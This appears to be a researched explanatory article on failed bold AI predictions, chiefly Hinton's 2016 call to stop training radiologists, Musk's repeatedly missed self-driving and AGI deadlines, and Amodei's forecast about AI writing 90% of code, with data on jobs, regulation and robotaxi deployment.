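# Failed bold AI predictions: radiologists, self-driving cars and other missed forecasts

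## Which bold AI predictions failed, and what counts as a failure?

Researchers founded artificial intelligence as a field in the mid-1950s, and almost from the start some of its best-known figures have predicted dates by which machines would match people at various tasks. Many of those dates have passed without the predictions coming true. Two cases from the last decade come up most often. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, but the United States now has more radiologists than it had then. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, has promised almost every year that the company's cars would soon drive themselves with nobody watching the road, but the driving software that Tesla sells to owners still needs a person to watch the road.

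Sceptics, who doubt that AI will advance or spread as fast as others say, cite these misses against boosters, who publicly predict fast, large gains from AI and often have a stake in the result. Boys Who Cried AI, an online collection of such forecasts, has 34 entries from 1958 to 2026, 20 of them past their deadline. The entries include a prediction about chess, another about how much of doctors' work machines will take over, and a remark by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, that his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. It helps to sort such varied statements before counting them as failures.

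### Capability, deployment and employment

AI forecasts can concern what a system will be able to do (capability), how widely people will use it (deployment), or how many jobs will remain in an occupation (employment). These forecasts can differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, separate technical capability from deployment and from wider social change. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines. Some of that 69-year gap may come from how the questions were framed, though framing alone can move the answers by only ten to fifteen years.

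So one statement can be right about capability and wrong about jobs. Take the claim that AI will write nearly all of a software company's code and so leave its programmers with nothing to do. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, the first half has more or less come true. The second half has not, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Claude writes 90% of the code, he said, "you need just as many software engineers", because people edit the output, write the hardest tenth themselves or supervise groups of models, as Tech Newsday reported in *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. (Amodei sells coding tools to firms full of programmers, so he has a reason to be reassuring.)

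A prediction that comes true late also differs from one that never comes true. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was thirty years late, so the forecast was useless to anyone planning for 1967, but anyone who had said a computer would never do it was also wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's most prominent early critic, wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) treats that as a fair description of the programs of the day, but one that later programs made outdated.

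Some statements that name a date are hardly forecasts. Urmson was describing what his team was working to achieve. A company that announces a launch date may be setting a target for its staff or giving customers a reason to buy now. People making a forecast in the strict sense say what they think is likely, preferably with a probability and a description of what would prove them wrong. Company heads tend to mix forecasts with targets and sales pitches, and listeners usually can't tell which they are hearing.

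### Simon's twenty years

Simon's most famous forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*, but he had already written it in 1960, for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of a business school. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either date.

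Simon's sentence reads differently in context. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that the original sentence begins with the word "Technologically". The next begins with "Economically" and predicts that people will keep the jobs in which they have the greatest comparative advantage. Under this economic principle, work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, if her lead in managing is larger. By the same logic, people would keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon expected people to keep doing manual work in rough surroundings, controlling machinery such as earth-movers, solving some kinds of open-ended problems, and providing face-to-face services.

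That is both a capability forecast and an employment forecast. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do but largely right about employment, the reverse of the programmer example.

Simon had some luck. People kept the rough and face-to-face jobs at least partly because machines couldn't do them, which is not the reason he gave. Langlois answers that the division of work would have been much the same anyway, since it pays to build machines that do one narrow thing very well. That argument looks weaker now that companies sell general-purpose language models, but it was a reasonable reading of the four decades after 1960.

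### The quotation that Minsky disowned

The other standard example is a forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, though it is uncertain whether he made it. The source is *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a journalist's feature in *Life* magazine about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky supposedly told Darrach that "we will have a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and it would reach genius level after a few months of teaching itself. Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable a little wishful and commonly asked for 15 years. Nobody had built such a machine by 1978 or by 1985.

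Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser cites two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were in the middle of changing computers. Darrach nevertheless describes watching the robot push a ramp across a room, climb it and knock a block off a platform. He also misspells Shakey, the robot's name, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

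Minsky may still have said something like the quotation. He had an interest in denying it, and Muehlhauser found no copy of the rebuttal and no firm record of what Minsky expected in 1970. But the evidence for the quotation is too weak to justify how heavily people rely on it, and Boys Who Cried AI lists it without mentioning the dispute. A more reliable example of a missed forecast is one that Minsky published himself. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is a loose deadline, but it had surely passed by the late 1990s.

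### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and concludes that people now commonly exaggerate it. But some of the most prominent researchers really were optimistic. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date to 1994, give or take ten years.

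Others of equal standing were far more careful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, who later founded Stanford's AI project, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

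The earliest survey dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Adult human-level machine intelligence was expected within 20 years by 27% of them, in 20 to 50 years by 32%, and in more than 50 years by 42%. So nearly three quarters rejected the kind of timetable that later writers attribute to the whole field. But disappointment had already begun to set in by 1972, and the same people might have answered differently in 1960. The great majority of early papers give no view on the pace of progress. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write down their doubts, which would leave optimists over-represented in any collection of old quotations.

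Bold forecasts with specific dates also came at an uneven rate. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' rules for one narrow job. Several senior researchers warned at the time against overselling them.

### Musk's dates for AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the modern name for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Musk used a stricter definition, "smarter than the smartest human", in a public conversation with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund in April 2024. Quartz reported that he said AGI would come "probably in the next year", then added "within two years". He thought an AI that could outdo all of humanity working together with computers was probably five years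 away.

According to Boys Who Cried AI, he predicted in 2020 that AI would become vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in 2026 that it would exceed the sum of human intelligence in 2031. If those quotations are accurate, he placed the larger milestone five years away in both 2024 and 2026.

The deadline for the 2020 forecast passed in 2025, and the deadline for the 2024 one passed in April 2026. By then, AI systems were well ahead of people on many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems with each other or with humans. But Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treat AGI as a future event, even under a definition easier to meet than Musk's, with prediction markets' central estimates falling in the 2030s. Musk's deadlines for AI surpassing humanity as a whole, 2029 and 2031, have not yet passed. His forecasts are hard to score partly because there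 is no agreed test for "smarter". The AI critic Gary Marcus, who offered him a bet on the 2024 forecast, pointed out that computers have been smarter than people in some respects for decades.

### Amodei's 90% of code

Amodei's forecast is much easier to check. On 10 March 2025 he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" "in three to six months", and that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. The 90% forecast fell due between June and September 2025. The twelve-month forecast fell due in March 2026, and people who quote it often leave out the "may".

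He did not say whose code he meant. The Information took him to mean 90% of all code, and on that reading the forecast missed badly. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of code in 2025.

The forecast also missed on the charitable reading, that he meant only Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the speech, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code, and that the 90% figure was true only of a minority of teams. The estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, and including scripts that are run once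 and discarded would bring it closer to 90%. Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and only when Benioff pressed him did he narrow this to many teams, "not uniformly".

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the company-wide share of code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). That was too high, judging by Anthropic's later figure. As of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By late October the company was reporting 90% in its stock market listing documents, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), and Europa Press' *Claude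 ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave the same figure a week later.

Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the mark fourteen to nineteen months after the forecast, rather than the predicted three to six. Redwood Research had guessed nine to fifteen months, which was much closer but probably still a little short.

Other places are further behind. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. The toolmaker JetBrains found a 47% share in its 2026 survey of developers, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, and these figures count somewhat different things. Even so, a spread from 47% to 90% is hard to explain by capability alone, because Anthropic sells Claude to everyone else. Most of the spread probably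 reflects how far each group of programmers has changed the way it works. Amodei's sentence was a forecast about deployment, although it sounded like a claim about what AI could do. It came true first at Anthropic, which had the most reason to use the product.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, the gain for engineers would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Anthropic has since reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain remains unclear.

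Amodei made another forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineers' work. That period ends in January 2027.

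## What did Hinton predict about radiologists, and what happened?

Hinton made his forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a retired radiologist's teaching website, gives the fullest wording. Hinton compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, since the software would "get a lot more experience". Then he hedged: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

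Retellings often omit the hedge that extends Hinton's deadline from 2021 to November 2026. One commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed judging the prediction at that later date by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists, leaving aside any rule that requires a doctor. That test is stricter than Hinton's claim, which was only that software would "do better".

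The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, splits the statement into a prediction that AI would take over the reading of images and advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction. The advice followed from the prediction only if reading images was most of the job, hospitals could use the software without a doctor, and the number of scans didn't grow too much. Hinton had no special knowledge of any of these. Gans admits he found the argument compelling at the time, and he recalls that neither of the two eminent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

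Radiologists pushed back. *Not So Elementary* (2016), a Radiological Society of North America report from its annual meeting, quotes the radiologist Eliot Siegel calling it "silly to think we'll be replaced in 20 years or in our lifetimes". He predicted that there would be more radiologists, and said two trainees had emailed him to ask whether they should quit. In 2024, a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

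### Jobs, training posts and pay

Siegel was right about the numbers. The United States has more radiologists than in 2016, though estimates of the increase differ. Yale researchers counted 38,306 in practice in 2022, up 12% from 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Relative to population, the increase was small, from 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. Some hospitals' radiology staffs have grown much faster. The Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, and by then its radiology department was using over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

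Hospitals also kept adding training posts. In 2025 they offered a record 1,208 in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In 2026 they offered 1,239, of which 98% were filled (AuntMinnie, 2026). Interventional radiologists, who carry out procedures while watching live images, train separately, and their posts bring the 2026 total to 1,478 (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). However, the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) found that the number of applicants for diagnostic posts had fallen by 15.5% since 2023. Fear of AI may be part of the reason, but nobody has shown that it is, and applicants still outnumber posts.

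Hospitals offered 1,090 radiology training posts a year in 2010 and more later, and training takes five or six years. If they had taken Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, the country would now have at least 5,000 fewer radiologists, or roughly one in eight of the workforce.

Evidence on vacancies for radiologists is weaker than it looks, because some of it concerns the technologists who operate the scanners. Mousa writes that vacancy rates are at all-time highs, a claim that probably goes back to a survey by a society that represents technologists, described in *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* (Allegretto, 2025). *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports a shortage of 600 staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but they are also technologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists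 were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 advertised jobs for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists do seem to be scarce, but partly because more of them are leaving. According to the ACR, the share who stop practising each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and much of that rise came before the pandemic.

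Two surveys show radiologists' pay rising quickly, but their figures look contradictory because they give almost the same average for different years. Medscape's average for 2025 is $571,000, up 9% from the year before, based on a sample of only about 177 radiologists (Stempniak, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). Doximity's average for 2024 is $571,749 (Radiology Business, *Radiology among 4 specialties seeing greatest year-over-year pay gains*). Its average for 2025 is $609,684, up 6.6% in a year when doctors' pay overall rose 2% (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, 2026). Mousa's figure of $520,000 probably comes from Medscape's previous report, since a 9% rise would bring it close to $571,000.

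### How well AI reads scans

Hinton's forecast about employment failed, and so did his advice. But his forecast about capability came true for one disease within about a year, at least on a benchmark. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has since cleared more than 700 radiology models, by Mousa's count.

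Most of these models detect one finding in one type of image. A model that checks a chest CT for lung nodules won't report a broken rib, so a radiologist would need dozens of models to cover a day's work. About 60% of the available models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans.

The models' accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals they weren't trained on, which use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers often don't check for this. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred, badly angled and ambiguous images, the ones doctors would most want help with. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

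Radiology had already had a similar disappointment. In the 1990s, companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. It did well in trials, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Researchers examined 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

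One likely reason is that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts caught 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. Apparently, many readers took the absence of a mark to mean the film was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

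Newer software has done much better at the same task. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and that the rate of false alarms was the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

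The main measure in MASAI was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The university describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that AI-supported screening was at most 18% worse on this measure, just within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. This is good evidence that software can replace a second reader, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test software working alone.

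Models that read a whole scan, rather than looking for one finding, arrived close to Hinton's later deadline. In March 2026 a Stanford team published Merlin, a model for abdominal CT scans that performed consistently on more than 44,000 scans from outside the original hospital, according to Yee in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. That consistency matters because earlier models had failed at new sites.

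In September *Science* published a stronger result, from the Chinese company Alibaba and its hospital partners. Their model, DAMO RADAR, learned from CT scans paired with the reports that doctors had written about them, and it can recognise 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the model and 26 radiologists each read scans from 300 patients. The model beat 23 of them on average, including all 15 juniors and eight of the 11 seniors, while the other three seniors did slightly better than the model. On nearly 40,000 real examinations its average AUC was 0.913. (AUC measures how well a test separates people who have a condition from people who don't: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

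The test left out the medical history, symptoms and laboratory results that a radiologist would normally have. This probably made it more favorable to the model than ordinary practice would be, though a model could be given such information too.

Other results from 2026 are more mixed. In a study of 212 chest X-rays, radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the best AI system's written reports and between 16% and 57% of the reports from three others, according to *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, a page by the company that makes the best system. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (2026) reports that doctors working with AI in a trial of liver scans found 51 lesions that others had overlooked, 15 of them malignant, but the trial had no comparison group. Yee (2026), in *Week in Review*, describes a study in which AI helped flag more lung nodules but saved no reading time.

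The five-year version of Hinton's prediction failed, but the ten-year version came closer to being right than is generally thought. By November 2026, AI could match or beat most radiologists at finding many specific diseases, and at reading abdominal CT scans from the image alone. Nobody had shown that it could do so across all the kinds of scan a radiology department handles, or against radiologists who had the patient's full record.

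### Why better image reading did not cut jobs

Most of the models hospitals could buy during those ten years were narrow, so hospitals could have handed little work over to them completely. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

Regulation and insurance rules would have limited the use of a better model too. To get FDA clearance for a tool that assists doctors, a company mainly has to show that the tool performs as well as products already on sale. A tool that works without a doctor has to meet a much higher standard, including proof that it will reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few that have met this standard. It may be used only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and it has to refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures aren't sharp enough.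 Developers who retrain an approved model need a new approval. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

Malpractice insurers are also wary. One faulty program could harm far more patients than one careless doctor, and missed or wrong diagnoses already account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Many policies now exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this exclusion by agreeing to pay the damages itself when a clinic follows the instructions.

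Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. In the DAMO RADAR study, radiologists needed 30.7% less time per scan with AI prompts. If every scan went that much faster, a radiologist with the 2012 division of time would save about 11% of the working week. That would be useful, but it would not justify closing training programmes.

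Finally, faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Across the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call this elastic demand, which means that when something gets cheaper or quicker, people use so much more of it that total spending or work goes up.

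### Is it mostly regulation?

Some hospital executives think the technology is ready and the rules are the obstacle. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, said in 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth, in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, answers that finding an abnormality is different from judging what it means for a particular patient. He adds that nobody has settled who would be responsible for the software's mistakes, and that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs. Both men have an interest in the question, since Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists.

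Katz's argument is strongest for screening mammograms, the example hospital leaders tend to give. But MASAI saved work largely by dropping the second reader, and American clinics normally have only one reader. Replacing that reader would require evidence on software reading mammograms alone, which MASAI can't provide. Seth's description of AI tools as mostly narrow is also becoming dated, though, now that one model can check 18 organs.

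A reader who commented on Mousa's essay makes a more careful version of the argument, saying that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing except read scans, so the 36% figure doesn't describe them. The reader thinks approval and payment rules explain much more than elastic demand does, and expects workers without such protection, such as software developers, to fare differently.

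This objection is probably right about why no hospital has let software read most of its scans alone, but it doesn't explain why the number of radiologists went up. The rules require a doctor to sign off on each scan but don't limit how many scans one doctor may read. If AI had doubled each radiologist's speed while the number of scans stayed flat, hospitals could have employed far fewer radiologists without breaking any rule.

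The demand argument also has a gap. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance, and both would have raised the number of scans without any AI. The best evidence that faster reading leads to more scans comes from the switch away from film twenty years ago. Most likely, the rules kept a doctor on nearly every scan, the tools saved that doctor only a little time, and demand grew mostly for other reasons. If so, a general model that saves a lot of time would be the first proper test of whether demand can keep up.

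### Hinton's account of his mistake

According to *Is the Singularity Near*, Hinton began revising his forecast in the months after the talk, when he learned how much radiologists do besides reading images. The New Republic reports that in 2023 he predicted that deep learning would take another 10 or 15 years to match them.

Hinton gave his fullest explanation in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* in June 2026. He said he had overlooked elastic demand and had based his picture of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, didn't much like people and only read scans. He called himself "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones. He said he didn't know for sure whether there would be more or fewer radiologists by then.

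His shorter account, from a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, is the one people usually cite. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports him as saying that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not direction. That is fair for image analysis, and the results of 2026 have made it look fairer. But he had also given career advice in Toronto, and a student who ignored it in 2016 now works in one of the best-paid specialties in American medicine.

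## What did Musk promise about self-driving cars, and what happened?

Musk has made dozens of forecasts about self-driving cars, most with a date, so his record also shows how he responded when they failed, whereas Hinton made one famous forecast about radiologists and later explained what he had got wrong.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 4, the software drives with nobody watching, but only under set conditions, such as inside a mapped area called a geofence. At Level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could. Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software Tesla sells to owners, is a Level 2 system despite its name.

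### Eleven years of deadlines

Eight of Musk's promises appear below. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver.

| Date | What Musk promised | Deadline | Time allowed | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of "full autonomy" in about three years | October 2018 | 3 years | Missed |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | 2 years | Missed |
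| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without one touch of the controls | End of 2017 | 14 months | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | 20 months | Missed; Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 | End of 2020 | Under 6 months | Missed; FSD is still Level 2 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi rides for probably half the US population | End of 2025 | 5 months | Missed; two areas, both with Tesla staff in the cars |
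| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | 11 months | Eight metropolitan areas in two states |
| 3 December 2026 | 99% confidence that unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | 13 months | Open |

Each of Musk's predictions set a deadline between five months and three years away. Between the first row and the last, eleven years and two months passed and the deadline moved nine years and two months later, a slip of about ten months per year. If his first estimate had been sound, he would have kept naming roughly the same date as it approached. His dates for AGI have slipped in a similar way.

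The comparison is a bit rough, since the promises variously concern a technology, a demonstration, a number of cars and a share of the country. Musk has also met some of his dates. In June 2025 he said Tesla would probably open its robotaxi service on the 22nd of that month, and it did. In January 2026 he said production of a new robotaxi would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. Those events were weeks or months away when he made the predictions, and mostly under Tesla's control.

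Musk's most cautious forecast was also one of his earliest. In October 2014 he predicted that in 2023 an owner would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination. No owner can do that yet, so that forecast is three years late so far, and the one he made a year later is eight years late.

Musk's confidence has not been a guide to his accuracy. In February 2019 he said he was certain that Tesla's self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, adding, "That is not a question mark." He gave the 99% figure at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports that he would be "shocked" if the software didn't work worldwide in 2027, but that he said its availability would depend on regulators.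 This forecast of the software's capability is hard to score, because if driverless Teslas are still illegal in most countries at the end of 2027, Musk can say that the software would have worked there.

### What Tesla has delivered

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 to a limited number of invited passengers. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button to stop the car. Early riders posted videos of smooth trips, but also of cars entering the wrong lane, braking for no visible reason and letting people out in the middle of junctions. In January 2026 some of the Austin cars began carrying passengers with no employee on board, the first time Tesla offered the public unsupervised driving.

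The service then spread to Dallas and Houston in April, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver. The zones with unsupervised rides range from 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely stayed off highways.

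Texas had about 420 Tesla robotaxis in early September and had registered 1,958 by 4 December, though some may not be carrying passengers. The registered cars include 1,224 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the fleet has driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. In October, Tesla put its unsupervised miles at 3.3 million. If the two figures count the same thing, the robotaxis drove twice as far in about six weeks as they had in the previous nine months. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but nobody outside Tesla has audited either number.

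This is still far below what Musk promised for 2026. About 34 million people, a tenth of the US population, live in the eight metropolitan areas with unsupervised rides, and most of the zones cover only part of their metropolitan area. Musk also predicted in April 2025 that "millions of Teslas" would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. The number is probably around two thousand.

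People who bought FSD for their own cars have waited longest. In July 2025 Musk thought they would have unsupervised driving in some places by the end of that year. On 21 October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a new date of the second quarter of 2027. He described unsupervised driving for owners as adding their cars to the robotaxi fleet, which Tesla manages. As Lambert points out, an owner's car would then drive itself only where Tesla's robotaxis already run, which is much less than Tesla has been selling since 2016.

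Tesla's safety record is encouraging but short. Tesla says there were no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human drivers in five large American cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or about twelve over 3.3 million miles. Zero is a good result even if Tesla chose easy routes. But human drivers have only about 0.2 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, or fewer than one over the same distance, so the absence of any is weak evidence of safety.

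Tesla's robotaxis appear to crash more often than human drivers when minor crashes are included. In January 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that the robotaxis, nearly all of which still had monitors on board, had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. It estimated that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including crashes not reported to the police. Federal regulators are looking into allegations that the robotaxis exceed speed limits near schools.

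### Waymo, and other people's forecasts

Others besides Musk expected driverless cars too soon. When Urmson, the head of Google's project, made his remark about his son's driving licence in March 2015, the boy was four and a half years from being old enough to drive, which put Urmson's deadline in late 2019. General Motors said in 2017 that its subsidiary Cruise would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Cruise didn't charge for driverless rides until 2022, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

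Google's project became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and has run a robotaxi service since 2020, according to Claims Journal (2026). So Urmson's team had driverless cars on the road about a year after his deadline, but in very few places. Almost every American sixteen-year-old who wants to get around by car still needs a licence.

Waymo's robotaxi service is now much bigger than Tesla's. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, and Alphabet's chief executive put the number at 15 in October. Waymo says it completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week. State data support a figure of that size. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard adds that Waymo's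 cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there, which affects whether the business can pay for itself.

In late October, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five markets within a week. Tesla's whole Houston zone is about that size, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. By June, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company blog post (2026). At that rate, they would take less than three weeks to match the total mileage Tesla now claims. In November, though, Tesla overtook Waymo in the number of robotaxis registered in Texas.

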